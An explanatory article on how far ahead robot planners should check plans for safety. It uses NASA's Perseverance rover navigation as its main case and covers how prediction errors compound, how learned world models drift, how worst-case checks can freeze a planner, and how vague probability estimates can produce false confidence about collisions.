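# How Far Ahead Should a Planner Check for Safety? Limited Safety Horizons under Growing Uncertainty

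## How a planner checks safety only part of the way ahead

A planner is a system that predicts the results of several possible courses of action and picks one. Driverless cars, drones, warehouse robots and some software agents use planners, many of which include a safety check that accepts or rejects a plan based on its predicted consequences. For example, a car's planner may discard a lane change because the predicted path passes too close to a cyclist. The check can be no more reliable than its predictions, which tend to get worse further into the future. Partly for this reason, designers often check only the first part of a plan, called the safety horizon, which engineers measure in steps, seconds or metres. If the horizon is too short, the check misses hazards just past its end, but a horizon that is too long makes the check rely on untrustworthy predictions and may lead it to reject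 plans that would have gone well.

This kind of planner works in a loop. Sensors provide an estimate of the current state. For each candidate plan, a model predicts a sequence of future states, called a rollout, using each prediction as the starting point for the next. The planner ranks the candidates by how well they serve its objective, applies the safety check, and carries out the first part of the best plan that passes. It then observes the result and plans again from there, which is called replanning. Control engineers call the whole scheme receding-horizon control or model predictive control.

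Engineers use the word "horizon" for more than one length in this loop, which causes some confusion. The part of the plan that the machine carries out before it replans is usually the shortest. The safety horizon is normally longer. The objective horizon is how far ahead the planner counts rewards or costs when it ranks plans, and it can extend well past the safety horizon. A planner can therefore choose a plan because of rewards or costs far ahead when it has checked only the nearest part of the route for safety.

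### The planning cycle of the Perseverance rover

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed in Jezero Crater on Mars on 18 February 2021, is a useful example because its engineers have published data on its driving. Operators on Earth send it instructions about once per sol (a Martian day, about 24 hours and 40 minutes), so it has to find its own way around most of the rocks it meets. By December 2025 it had driven more than 42 km, over 90% of that autonomously, according to *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Its predecessor, Curiosity, had driven about 6% of its distance autonomously.

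The planning software is called Enhanced Autonomous Navigation (ENav). Masahiro Ono of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) and his colleagues described it in a November 2025 study in *IEEE Transactions on Field Robotics*. IEEE Spectrum's *Perseverance Smashes Autonomous Driving Record on Mars* (2026) summarises the study. Planning on Mars is easy in one respect, because almost nothing there moves. The difficulty, Ono told the magazine, is the "enormous uncertainty" of ground that nobody has mapped in enough detail to drive on.

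*Machine Learning Based Path Planning for Improved Rover Navigation* (Abcouwer, Daftry and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper from the same laboratory, describes the cycle. Two cameras photograph the ground from slightly different positions, and the rover's software computes distances from the differences between the images. ENav enters the results in a height map, a grid centred on the rover with one average height per cell. It then uses the height map to make a coarser cost map that covers a larger area, in which steep, rough or slow ground has a higher cost. A cell gets an infinite cost if its tilt is extreme or if it lies in a keep-out zone, which the operators have put off limits. Ground that the cameras have not yet imaged gets a finite cost, higher than that of known flat ground.

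The planner then considers candidate paths. Perseverance cannot steer while it drives, so each path is a turn on the spot followed by arcs of constant curvature. The default set in the 2020 experiments has 14 turns (including no turn), followed by a choice of 11 arcs of 3 m and then another 11 of the same length. This gives 14 × 11 × 11 = 1,694 paths, reaching about 6 m ahead. IEEE Spectrum reports about 1,700 paths, typically within 6 m, for the rover on Mars.

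ENav ranks all of these paths quickly before it checks any of them closely. The cost of a path includes the time its manoeuvres take and the cost of the cells it crosses. It also includes an estimate of the lowest-cost route from the end of the path to the goal, which ENav computes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding such routes through a network. This estimate makes the objective horizon so long. The goal was 80 m away in the simulated trials, and in a long-distance campaign in 2022 the operators set waypoints about 120 m apart. ENav can therefore rank one 6 m path above another because of ground tens of metres beyond both, some of which the cameras may never have seen.

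The clearance check, called Approximate Clearance Evaluation (ACE), takes a lot of computation. To find out exactly how a six-wheeled vehicle with a jointed suspension would settle on rough ground, a computer has to solve a nonlinear optimisation problem by repeated approximation. Otsu and Ghosh (2018), in *Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems*, judged that calculation intractable on the rover's slow processor and replaced the exact answer with bounds. For a given position and heading, ACE finds the highest and lowest ground in a box around the place where each wheel might stand. From those heights it computes bounds on the rover's tilt, its suspension angles and the clearance between its belly and the terrain. If any bound falls outside the limits set by the engineers, ACE rejects the path. The method is conservative. It will reject some paths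 that the rover could have driven, but it should not pass one that breaks the limits, provided that the height map is right and the wheels end up inside their boxes.

Whether the wheels end up where predicted depends mostly on slip. Wheels slide on sand and slopes, so the rover's position becomes less certain the further it drives. McHenry, Abcouwer and colleagues (2020), in *Mars 2020 Autonomous Rover Navigation*, explain that ENav handles this by using larger wheel boxes further along the path, based on a slip model that accounts for the slopes on the way. The larger boxes are a margin, extra distance or slack kept from a hazard to allow for prediction error. They also make the check stricter with distance, because when a box grows, the highest point inside it can't get lower and the lowest can't get higher. A rock just beside the wheel track may not affect a path one metre out but may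 rule out the same path at five metres.

ENav runs ACE on the ranked list from the top. Once a path passes, ENav keeps checking others, up to a set number, and then chooses the best-scoring path that has passed. The rover carries out only the first manoeuvre of that path, either the first metre of an arc or the first 30 degrees of a turn, and the cycle starts again with new images. ENav therefore checks about 6 m of path for about 1 m of driving, and it chooses that path by taking into account a goal much further away. If the rover keeps to roughly the same route, ENav will have checked most of the ground several times before the rover drives over it, each time from closer by and with smaller boxes.

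Curiosity had to stop for its calculations, whereas Perseverance drives one step while ENav chooses the next. At the wheels' top speed of 4.2 cm per second, a metre takes about 24 seconds. ENav therefore plans from the place where it predicts the current step will end, and its newest terrain data come from images taken two steps before the one it is planning. ENav checks the chosen motion again, using a newer position estimate, just before the rover executes it. McHenry and colleagues count robustness to the resulting errors among the hardest problems in the design, which suggests that the engineers could not assume even a one-metre prediction would be accurate.

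### Computing power, camera range and uncertainty

ENav checks only six metres ahead, although the rover may cover several hundred metres in a day. Growing uncertainty, which the wheel boxes show, limits how far it can usefully check, but so do the processor and the cameras. The available evidence does not cleanly separate the effects of the three.

The processor is a radiation-hardened RAD750 running at 133 MHz, and housekeeping takes about half of its cycles. Abcouwer and colleagues estimate that one ACE evaluation takes it 10 to 20 milliseconds. The 1,694 paths share their opening arcs, so there are 154 first arcs and 1,694 second arcs. Checking every arc at 25 cm intervals means twelve checkpoints per arc, or 22,176 evaluations in total, which would take over three minutes of computing for a metre of driving. The team treated 275 evaluations, some three to four seconds, as the point beyond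 which the rover might have to halt and wait, and in its simulations 20% of planning cycles in difficult terrain exceeded that threshold. This is why ACE checks only the top of the list. *MLNav* (2022) points out that ENav may therefore choose a worse path when the best one is below the cut-off. If the only feasible path is at the bottom, ENav has to work through the whole list to find it.

Computing power limits how far ahead a planner can check, as well as how many paths it can check, because the paths form a branching tree. Adding one more layer of eleven arcs to the tree would extend the check by 3 m but multiply the time needed to analyse it by eleven.

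The cameras also limit how far ahead the rover can check. A small error in matching the two images causes a larger distance error for ground further away, and rocks hide whatever lies behind them. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead* reports that the software looks for potential hazards up to 15 m away. The path tree reaches only 6 m, so the paths end before the view does, but the accuracy of the view may still matter well inside 15 m.

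Abcouwer's team also tested a longer tree, which reached 9 m. They ranked its paths with the help of a neural network trained to predict which ground ACE would reject. The network only improved the ranking, so every chosen path still had to pass ACE itself. To limit computation, the team kept only the best-ranked arc in each group of eleven at the second level, which left 154 paths, and then grew eleven new arcs from each. The number of complete paths stayed at 1,694.

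In difficult simulated terrain, the rover reached its goal in 59.9% of trials with the 9 m tree and 69.3% with the 6 m tree, with ENav taking the first path that passed in both cases. When the team instead used the extra computing for a wider tree, with 4,050 paths that still reached only 6 m, success rose to 73.9%. The team offers several possible reasons for the drop at 9 m. Stereo estimates of terrain that far away may be too inaccurate, the paths may lose their value once slip has accumulated over the distance, and the extra complexity may have caused more trials to run out of time. The team adds that a better pruning method might have improved the result, which is a confound because the 9 m tree had discarded most of its second-level arcs. This one simulated comparison shows that looking farther ahead can make a planner worse, but too much changed at once for it to show that 6 m is the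 right length. The rover did not violate a safety limit in any of the experiments, and every failed trial ended because time ran out or ENav found no path.

On Mars, too, a drive ends if ENav finds no safe path, and the operators then work out the best way forward. A fallback is a manoeuvre, already checked, that the system can use when it finds no new safe plan. Stopping is a dependable fallback for a rover because so little moves on Mars, but it often delays the rover by a sol or more.

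### The stop on sol 385

In March and April 2022, the Perseverance team set out to reach the remains of an ancient river delta as fast as possible. Rankin, Del Sesto and colleagues report in *Perseverance Rapid Traverse Campaign* that the rover covered 5,063.4 m in 31 sols (Martian days), with its autonomy software planning 94.8% of the distance. Over weekends, the operators sent instructions for three sols at once. Under one such plan, for sols 383 to 385, the rover drove 241 m on the first sol, 215 m on the second, and 14 m on the third before it stopped, for a total of 469.786 m.

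The rover had no obstacle in front of it that its wheels could not clear. Its route ran through a narrow corridor between the rims of two craters, and the operators had laid keep-out zones over both craters to keep the rover out of them. ENav analyzes only the geometry of the terrain, so people have to mark sand traps and other dangers that a height map does not reveal. They draw the zones on maps made from orbit. To stay out of a zone, the rover has to estimate its position on the orbital map, and this estimate had become too uncertain.

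Perseverance tracks its position by visual odometry. It photographs the ground about once per metre, and software measures how far features have shifted between images. This works well over short distances, but each measurement has a small error and the errors add up. *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover* (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024) reports how the uncertainty in position grew over a later drive of 655.8 m on sols 717 to 719. The uncertainty was zero at the start, because specialists on Earth had just placed the rover on the map, and it rose steadily to 32.92 m, about 5% of the distance driven. JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026) gives a position error of up to 35 m on long drives.

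The onboard software allows for this much as it allows for wheel slip. As the uncertainty grows, the software enlarges the keep-out zones and shrinks the keep-in zones, the areas in which the operators permit driving. A corridor between two keep-out zones narrows from both sides, so if each zone grew by the full 32.92 m of that later drive, the corridor would lose almost 66 m of width. On sol 385 the enlarged zones met and closed the corridor. No path could guarantee that the rover would stay out of both zones, so every path failed. This is an example of freezing, in which a planner fails to act because every available plan fails its safety check.

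The wheel boxes allow for error in the next few metres, which the rover has yet to drive. Each replanning cycle removes most of that error, because new images show where the rocks are relative to the rover's current position. The error on the orbital map had built up over hundreds of metres already driven, and the new images did not remove it. A photograph can show that a rock is two metres ahead while the map positions of both rock and rover remain uncertain by tens of metres. Replanning about once a metre throughout the drive therefore kept the rover safe from rocks but could not establish where the crater rims were.

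A longer prediction would not have helped either. The operators knew the route and roughly how fast the uncertainty would grow, and before the drive they had predicted that the zones might close the corridor. Their prediction was correct, but the rover still stopped. It could continue once the operators had new images from the place where it had halted. They used these to determine its position, confirm where the rims lay and reset the uncertainty, and on the next sol the rover drove another 245 m along its route.

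### Resetting the uncertainty without help from Earth

Perseverance could already do something similar for its heading by itself. Its gyroscopes track which way the rover points, but their error builds up over time. When a conservative bound on the error passes a threshold, the rover finds the Sun with its cameras and takes a new absolute measurement. For the 2022 campaign, the team let the rover make this check and correction in the middle of a drive. Position was harder to determine because Mars has no satellite navigation. Specialists on Earth had to compare a panorama from the rover with the orbital map by hand, which according to JPL could take a day or more. No plan had run for more than three sols without human review, and the longest drive under such a plan was 699.9 m.

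Mars Global Localization automates the comparison. Its algorithm, described in detail in *Censible* (Nash, Dwight and colleagues, 2024), starts from a full panorama, normally five pairs of stereo images. It corrects the brightness, computes the shape of the ground and projects the result into a view from directly above. Then it slides this view across the part of the orbital map where the rover might be and looks for the best match. Because orbital and rover images differ greatly in light and shadow, the algorithm records which of each pixel's eight neighbours are darker and compares those patterns instead of comparing brightness directly. It also compares heights. The offset that gives the best match is the correction to the rover's position.

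The researchers tested the method on all 264 panoramas available from the mission, taken over two and a half years. The average error was 0.36 m and the largest was 1.07 m. Two more conventional ways of matching the images were each off by more than 5 m on over 200 of the same panoramas. The researchers measured error as the distance from positions that mapping experts had worked out by hand. Those positions are accurate only to about half a metre, so small differences in error mean little. The absence of large errors is the more useful result, but it depends on how much the rover observes. When the researchers used one stereo pair instead of the whole panorama, six of the 264 results were off by more than 5 m.

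A badly wrong position fix would be dangerous because it would shrink the keep-out zones around the wrong place. The rover could then drive towards a crater rim with less margin than if its position had not been corrected. The team had particular reason to worry about this because the algorithm runs on a commercial processor that has no protection against radiation, and some of its memory cells had begun to fail. Perseverance originally used this processor to relay data to the Ingenuity helicopter, and the algorithm runs there because the rover's main computers are too slow. The software now avoids the cells known to be bad and runs the algorithm at least twice. A main computer accepts the answer only if two runs agree within set tolerances, initially 10 cm, and the result passes several other tests.

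The rover first used the method in regular operations on 2 February 2026, after an autonomous drive of 159 m. Nash, Verma and colleagues report in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions* that the first run failed on a corrupted image file and the next two gave identical answers. The correction moved the rover's estimated position by 1.27 m and reduced the radius of uncertainty from 8.4 m to 1.5 m. Before the correction, the software had been allowing for more than six times the actual error. One drive is too little to generalise from, and a bound meant to hold in bad cases should be well above the error in an ordinary one. Still, a larger bound enlarges the keep-out zones, so a rover can stop in front of a corridor they have closed even when its position estimate is nearly right. A second run on 16 February, after a drive of 36 m, moved the estimated position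 by 35 cm.

JPL expects that Perseverance can now be commanded to drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. So far, that forecast rests on two short drives. The method needs an orbital map on board, and the map the team sent for these drives covered about one square kilometre. The team plans to run the method once per sol, after the day's driving, so uncertainty will still build up within each sol but will no longer carry over to the next. ENav still checks only about six metres of ground ahead at a time. A corridor like the one on sol 385 should nevertheless stay open if the rover fixed its position the evening before, because the keep-out zones on either side will have grown during only one day's driving.

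## How prediction error grows along a plan

How far ahead a safety check is useful depends on the size of the prediction error at the first step and on how quickly it grows after that. Errors may partly cancel, add up, amplify one another, or shrink as the machine corrects them. Each pattern has a simple formula, and comparing the formulas makes it clear why a better model sometimes extends a useful check many times over but sometimes barely extends it.

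### Errors that add up

If each step of a rollout adds an independent random error to the predicted position, equally likely to fall on either side, the errors partly cancel. Their variances (the squares of their typical sizes) add, so n errors of typical size s give a total error of typical size s√n. A hundred steps with typical errors of 1 cm therefore produce a total error of about 10 cm, instead of the 1 m they would produce if none of the errors cancelled.

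In *Optimal and Risk-Aware Path Planning considering Localization Uncertainty for Space Exploration Rovers*, Sánchez-Ibáñez, Sanchez-Cuevas and Olivares-Mendez used this formula to set margins for a small rover that gets no outside correction of its position. Their planner widens each obstacle by an amount proportional to the square root of the distance the rover must drive to reach it. In one test, four small obstacles stood around the starting point, each 2.5 m away. The simulated speed sensor was very noisy, and its settings imply a typical position error of about 0.47 m at that distance. The planner found a path at 95.45% confidence, which needs a margin of twice the typical error, but not at 99.73%, which needs three times the typical error, or about 1.4 m.

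Berscheid, Meißner and Kröger (2021), in *Learning a Generative Transition Model for Uncertainty-Aware Robotic Manipulation*, also assumed independent errors in their work on a robot arm that picks objects out of a bin. To save time, the robot skipped some of its photographs and worked from predicted images. It added up the variances of these predictions and took a new photograph when the total passed a threshold. In tests with 1,080 grasp attempts, the success rate fell from 98.7% immediately after a photograph to about 90% after three predicted steps.

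Errors that always point the same way add up instead of cancelling, so they grow in proportion to distance. A vehicle whose heading is off by 1 degree ends up about 1.75 m to one side after 100 m (100 × sin 1°) and 3.5 m after 200 m. Perseverance's position uncertainty grew in much the same way on its long drives. Even a small constant error eventually outgrows random noise. If each step adds 10 cm of noise and 1 cm of bias, each contributes about 1 m after 100 steps, and the bias dominates from then on. Sánchez-Ibáñez's team included a bias term in its sensor model but set it to zero, so the team's margins would be too small for a rover with a constant sensor error.

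### Errors that feed on themselves

In both of these patterns, an early error doesn't affect the size of later ones, but in many systems it does. For example, if a model slightly misplaces the point where one billiard ball hits another, it also gets the angle of the rebound wrong, and its prediction of the next collision is even less accurate.

Let e(n) be the error after n steps. The next prediction has two sources of error. The model adds a new error of up to c, which it could make even from the correct state. It also starts from a state that is already wrong by e(n), and the step multiplies that error by a factor of up to L. In the worst case, therefore:

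e(n+1) = L e(n) + c

If the first state is exactly right, the error is c after one step, c + Lc after two and c + Lc + L²c after three. The sum after n steps is:

e(n) = c(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits Asadi and colleagues with analyzing this kind of growth in 2018. L is a Lipschitz constant.

If L = 1.1 and c = 0.01, each step increases the existing error by 10% and adds another 0.01. The error is 0.16 after 10 steps and 11.6 after 50, and it stays below a margin of 1 for about 25 steps. Halving c extends this to only about 32 steps, and cutting c tenfold extends it to about 48. Reducing L to 1.05 with c unchanged gives about 37 steps, so halving the growth rate helps more than halving the error added at each step.

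When L is 1, the error is c × n, so it grows in proportion to n. When L is below 1, each step shrinks the error already present, and the total stays under c/(1 − L) however long the rollout is. With L = 0.9 and c = 0.01, that limit is 0.1. Feedback that corrects errors can bring L below 1.

In the first three examples in this table, the prediction error reaches the margin of 1 after about 25 steps, but halving the one-step error delays this by very different amounts.

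| Pattern | Error after n steps | Steps to reach 1 | Steps if the one-step error halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, s = 0.2 | s√n | 25 | 100 |
| Constant bias, b = 0.04 | b × n | 25 | 50 |
| Amplified errors, L = 1.1, c = 0.01 | c(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) | about 25 | about 32 |
| Corrected errors, L = 0.9, c = 0.01 | below c/(1 − L) = 0.1 | never | never |

Engineers who halve their model's one-step error therefore need to know how the error grows before they can say how much further ahead they could check for safety. In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert and Pister (2022) found that the system's own dynamics were the strongest factor in the shape and size of long-range error, in both simulated and real systems.

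The formula gives a worst case, and actual errors can be much smaller. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives the same bound for models of networks, in which an error at one node can spread to its neighbours. The paper estimates amplification factors between 8.7 and 224.9 per step for seven network shapes. At those rates, errors would become enormous within a few steps. Yet the median squared error after 32 steps was at most 0.0005 for every shape, and it was hardly growing. Five of the 21 runs diverged, but none of them used the fully connected network, which had the highest factor. L measures the most that a step could stretch an error, and most steps stretch it much less. A safety horizon calculated from a worst-case L could therefore be much too short.

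### Chance, ignorance and future corrections

Some prediction error comes from chance events, such as gusts of wind, which more data can't eliminate. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the system, such as an inaccurate estimate of a tyre's grip, and more data can reduce it. The two also tend to grow differently along a plan. The effects of independent gusts partly cancel, but a wrong grip value can push every step of a rollout in the same direction.

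The boundary between them depends on what information the model gets. Khan and Šiljak (2026) point out in *Nothing to Disagree About* that a quantity that can't be determined from the model's inputs acts like random noise in its predictions, even if an engineer could easily measure it.

Predictions also differ in whether they include future corrections. An open-loop prediction is based on a fixed sequence of actions, which the machine doesn't adjust in response to what it observes. A closed-loop prediction includes the corrections the machine will make as it observes the results. Suppose that in the example with L = 1.1, the machine removes 20% of its deviation at every step. The effective factor becomes 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88, and the error never exceeds 0.083, compared with 11.6 after 50 steps without corrections.

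A planner that replans uses feedback to make corrections, but each plan it checks may assume there will be no feedback. Model predictive control, for example, solves an open-loop problem at each step, according to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026). *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Optimal Linear Feedback for Mobile Robots* (2024) includes feedback in the plan itself, as a rule that adjusts each command in proportion to how far the robot, or a person nearby, has departed from the prediction.

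New measurements can greatly reduce prediction error. In a simulation in *Trajectory Planning Under Environmental Uncertainty With Finite-Sample Safety Guarantees* (2021), uncertainty about another car's speed kept growing in open loop but soon levelled off when the planner received new measurements. Raghavan and Singh (2026), in *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?*, simulated a wheeled robot with biased motion sensors. Its position error averaged 1.50 m when it relied on those sensors alone, and 0.14 m when it used a standard method to combine their data with occasional sightings of known landmarks.

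Raghavan and Singh also tested whether errors in recorded tests predict how well a robot will follow a path. They ranked six position estimators by their error in rollouts of various lengths and compared each ranking with the ranking by path-following error. For rollouts of 80 steps, or eight seconds, the rank correlation was 0.90 when landmark data arrived at every step (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation). Without landmark data it was 0.32, and the rollout test did not pick the best estimator in any of the 24 sensing conditions. For five-step rollouts, the correlation was at least 0.90 with or without landmark data. Long rollouts were therefore misleading mainly when they left out the landmark corrections that the robot would receive in operation. But a planner cannot use landmark sightings that have not happened yet, so it can only allow for their likely effect.

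### Why learned models drift

Many planners now use learned world models, neural networks that predict how their surroundings will respond to actions. These models are usually trained to predict the next real state from a real state and an action. In a rollout, the model starts from a real state but then receives its own predictions. For a small drone, *SkyJEPA* (Rao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the input at every later step as the true state shifted by all the error so far. That input may be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's accuracy on real states is a poor guide to its accuracy on these inputs. This means that c itself, in the earlier formula, can grow along the rollout.

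*Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) directly tests this feedback in models that predict how a situation described in text will change. The researchers inserted a false fact into the model's state. When the model took its own predictions as input, the false fact kept affecting later predictions. Its effect faded when the model reasoned about the future in structured steps without feeding predicted states back in.

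Another remedy is to train the model on its own rollouts, so that it also learns from flawed inputs. Singh (2026), in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, tested this on ten 20-second recordings of a four-legged walking robot, holding out each in turn for testing. At 368 steps, about seven seconds, a model trained only on single steps had 5.9 times the error of one trained on rollouts, and it did worse on all ten recordings. On the two recordings for which Singh gives the comparison, it was less accurate than always guessing the average state. For one-step predictions, it was slightly more accurate than the rollout-trained model, though not consistently across recordings. A developer who compared only one-step errors could therefore have chosen the worse model for long plans.

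### Measured error in world models

Rao and colleagues used drone tests to separate the error caused by feeding a model's predictions back into it from the model's other errors. They divided the model's error in a rollout by its error when it received the true state at every step. For a model that predicts the drone's state directly, this ratio passed 1 at about step 12 and reached about 2.4 at step 60, three seconds into the flight. For a model that predicts in a compact internal code, the ratio was about 1.4 at step 60. Average position error was 8.80 m for the direct model and 1.43 m for the full version of the internal-code model. More than half of this improvement came from building basic physics into the part that converts the code back into positions and speeds. With an ordinary converter, the error was 5.56 m.

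Short tests can hide differences in how well models predict further ahead. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) compares two models on a recording of a walking robot. For the first 32 steps, both predicted the joint angles to within about 2 degrees. By step 96, one model's predicted pose had collapsed, while the other model was still only about 5 degrees off at step 160. The two models would have looked about equal in a 32-step test, though this is a single illustrative recording.

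*SmallWorlds* (Li, Xia et al., 2025) compared four model designs over 90 predicted steps in simple physics tasks, games and robot simulations. One of them, MoSim, learns equations of motion and was the most accurate on several physics tasks. Its error was low at short range but grew exponentially on longer rollouts. Li and colleagues suggest this is because MoSim predicts each state only from the one before, without a longer history that might correct mistakes. Error grew more slowly in the other three designs. For an object set spinning, error fell later in the rollout, probably because the object came to rest.

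Prediction error does not have to grow exponentially. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals, to limit how far each step can move the predicted state. The prediction's distance from its starting point then grows at most linearly with the number of steps, and the researchers report much less compounding error. However, the guarantee limits the prediction's movement rather than its error, so a rollout can stay within the limit and still be wrong.

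Errors also matter more in some parts of a prediction than in others, because a planner has to predict how outcomes will differ between actions. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) tested how well three versions of a model predicted the effect of different actions on speed five steps later in a simulated running task. All three were less accurate than assuming the actions would make no difference. Their predictions looked broadly right across the whole internal state, but the part that represented speed moved in the wrong direction and too far. Five versions of another model avoided this severe failure. Where it does occur, a planner that checks even five steps ahead could choose the wrong plan.

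### Estimates of a model's own error

If a planner had a good estimate of its prediction error, it could shorten its safety check whenever predictions become unreliable. The usual way to estimate this error is to train several models with different random starting values or training samples, then measure how much their predictions disagree. Greater disagreement is taken as a sign of larger error, but this method can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

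Singh found that disagreement between models can rank errors well while greatly understating their size. In a published model of the walking robot, the rank correlation between disagreement and error was 0.90 over 100 steps, but only 4.6% of errors fell within one standard deviation of the prediction, when about 68% should have. This was partly because the software fed the models' average prediction back to all of them at every step, which kept their predictions from diverging. Letting each model continue from its own predictions raised the 4.6% to 33%. Singh also rescaled the estimates separately for each rollout length. This corrected the one-standard-deviation figure, but at 100 steps only 84% of errors fell within two standard deviations, when 95% should have. The large errors outside that range matter most for a safety margin.

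Disagreement can also fall while error is growing. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a widely used type of world model that learns from images. In 50-step rollouts from unfamiliar states, disagreement started high but soon fell to the level seen in familiar states, even as the predicted body positions moved further from the true ones. The rollouts seemed to drift towards situations common in training, where the models agreed. The predicted rewards were also too high, so a planner could rate a plan highly because of the same errors that disagreement had failed to reveal.

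Khan and Šiljak tested three models of a simulated disc pushing a T-shaped block. Disagreement rose throughout their 50-step rollouts, but among predictions of the same length, its rank correlation with error in the block's position fell from 0.56 after one step to 0.22 by step 15. When they pooled predictions of all lengths, counting steps ranked the errors as well as disagreement did. In Singh's walking-robot data, disagreement did better than a step count, so its usefulness depends on the system.

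Khan and Šiljak then made the floor slippery partway through the runs, so the block kept sliding after a push. One-step prediction error rose to 2.79 times its level in the same runs without the change, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times that level for disagreement. An alarm set to go off in 5% of normal runs went off in only 2% of the slippery ones. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

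Each model received three successive images, which showed how the block was moving, but made almost no use of the motion. Replacing the two earlier images with copies of the current one barely changed its accuracy. Friction had been the same throughout the training data, so the models had never needed to infer it from the block's movement. All three models made the same mistake on the slippery floor, so disagreement between them could not reveal it. The study covers one task, and its models had only about 5% as much training as the published model they replicate, but that model also made almost no use of the motion.

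The slippery floor did affect a more direct measure, roughly doubling the difference between the predicted and actual next images in the models' internal encoding. A planner can use this difference to judge whether to trust its next rollout, but only after the robot has taken the step.

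## What a safety check reports when it looks too far ahead

A safety check has to accept or reject a plan based on an uncertain prediction. Worst-case checks work out every place where a hazard could be and reject any plan that enters one. Probability checks calculate the probability of a collision and reject plans above a threshold. The two kinds mostly agree when the prediction is accurate. When the prediction is vague, as it usually is far along a plan, a worst-case check tends to reject every plan, while a probability check may accept every plan, including one that leads straight into a collision.

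### How a worst-case check freezes the planner

Suppose a person standing in the middle of a corridor 6 m wide can walk at up to 1.5 m per second in any direction. A worst-case check rules out a circle around the person whose radius grows by 1.5 m every second. One second ahead, a small robot still has room to pass on either side. Two seconds ahead, the circle touches both walls, so the check rejects any plan to pass the person later than that, even if the person never moves.

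Free space runs out sooner when there are more moving obstacles. In *Dynamic Risk Tolerance*, Chiang, HomChaudhuri and colleagues (2016) simulated a robot among moving obstacles and measured the area that each obstacle could occupy with a probability above 1%. The total of these areas equalled the area of the whole environment 8.8 seconds ahead with 15 obstacles, and 4.2 seconds ahead with 20. They used these times as rough estimates of when every path would break a 1% limit. The areas can overlap, so some free space may remain for longer.

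This failure is called freezing, and it stopped Perseverance on sol 385. Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the Robot*, described it in robots moving through crowds, where a robot may make unnecessary manoeuvres instead of stopping. They argued that the problem had little to do with the predictions of each person's movements or the uncertainty in those predictions, so more accurate predictions would do little to fix it.

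For example, if people in a dense crowd are walking towards the robot and the gaps between them are narrower than the robot, it has no free path, even if the planner knows exactly where each person would walk if the robot weren't there. People get through such crowds because others step aside, and a planner that predicts each person separately leaves this out. In a later paper, *Robot navigation in dense human crowds*, Trautman and his colleagues argued that a robot can avoid freezing if it anticipates this cooperation, and they developed a prediction model that includes it.

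Their argument applies only to hazards that can react. Crater rims can't move, and uncertainty alone was enough to stop the rover. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023) also attributes freezing to large prediction uncertainty, for example over long horizons. It adds that planners which model interaction have not come with quantifiable safety guarantees. A planner that expects people to make way will accept some plans that are dangerous if someone is looking at a phone and doesn't move.

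### How vagueness lowers the probability of a collision

Suppose a model predicts that two objects will meet head-on. They collide if their centres come within 10 m of each other, which is their combined radius. The error in their predicted relative position is Gaussian, with standard deviation s in each of two dimensions. The probability of a collision is then:

P = 1 − exp(−100/(2s²))

The collision probability is 86% when s is 5 m but only 0.5% when s is 100 m, although the best estimate is a direct hit in both cases. A planner with a 1% threshold would reject the plan in the first case and accept it in the second. Once s exceeds about 71 m, it would accept any plan, because even a predicted direct hit, which has the highest collision probability for a given s, falls below the threshold. If s grows by 5 m with every step, the planner rejects a plan with a direct hit predicted one step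 ahead but accepts one with a direct hit predicted 15 steps ahead.

The next table compares this direct hit with two other predictions. In one, the objects' centres pass 50 m apart. In the other, a vehicle stays 50 m from the straight edge of a cliff.

| Standard deviation s | Collision, direct hit predicted | Collision, 50 m miss predicted | Going over the cliff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 86% | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
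| 16 m | 18% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| 35 m | 4.0% | 1.5% | 7.7% |
| 100 m | 0.50% | 0.44% | 31% |
| 200 m | 0.12% | 0.12% | 40% |

At 200 m, the predicted hit and the predicted miss have almost the same probability of collision, so the check can no longer distinguish them. The result for the cliff is different because everything beyond its edge is dangerous. Greater uncertainty spreads the vehicle's possible positions over a wider area, and almost half of that area is beyond the edge. With the same 1% threshold, a long check would therefore stop the vehicle 50 m from a cliff but let it drive into another vehicle.

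### The dispute over satellite collisions

Satellite operators face this problem with every conjunction, a predicted close approach between two objects in orbit. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2019) notes that satellites are metres across, while their predicted positions are usually uncertain by hundreds of metres, and can be uncertain by kilometres more than a week ahead. If the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the two objects, an analyst will compute at least 99.5% confidence that they will miss, whatever the tracking data show, a result the paper calls false confidence.

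They trace it to treating ignorance as if it were chance. If two satellites are on a collision course and a faulty thruster pushes one of them in a random direction, a stronger push makes a collision less likely. Poor tracking data also spread out the calculated positions, which lowers the calculated probability of a collision, but they do not move the satellite.

Lowering the threshold helps only until the uncertainty grows too large. NASA's conjunction analysts treated a computed probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculated that this threshold would catch 91.2% of impending head-on collisions if the uncertainty were ten times the combined size of the two objects, 64.8% if it were twenty times, and none if it were more than about 34 times. To detect collisions at a constant rate, the operator would need a different threshold for every conjunction.

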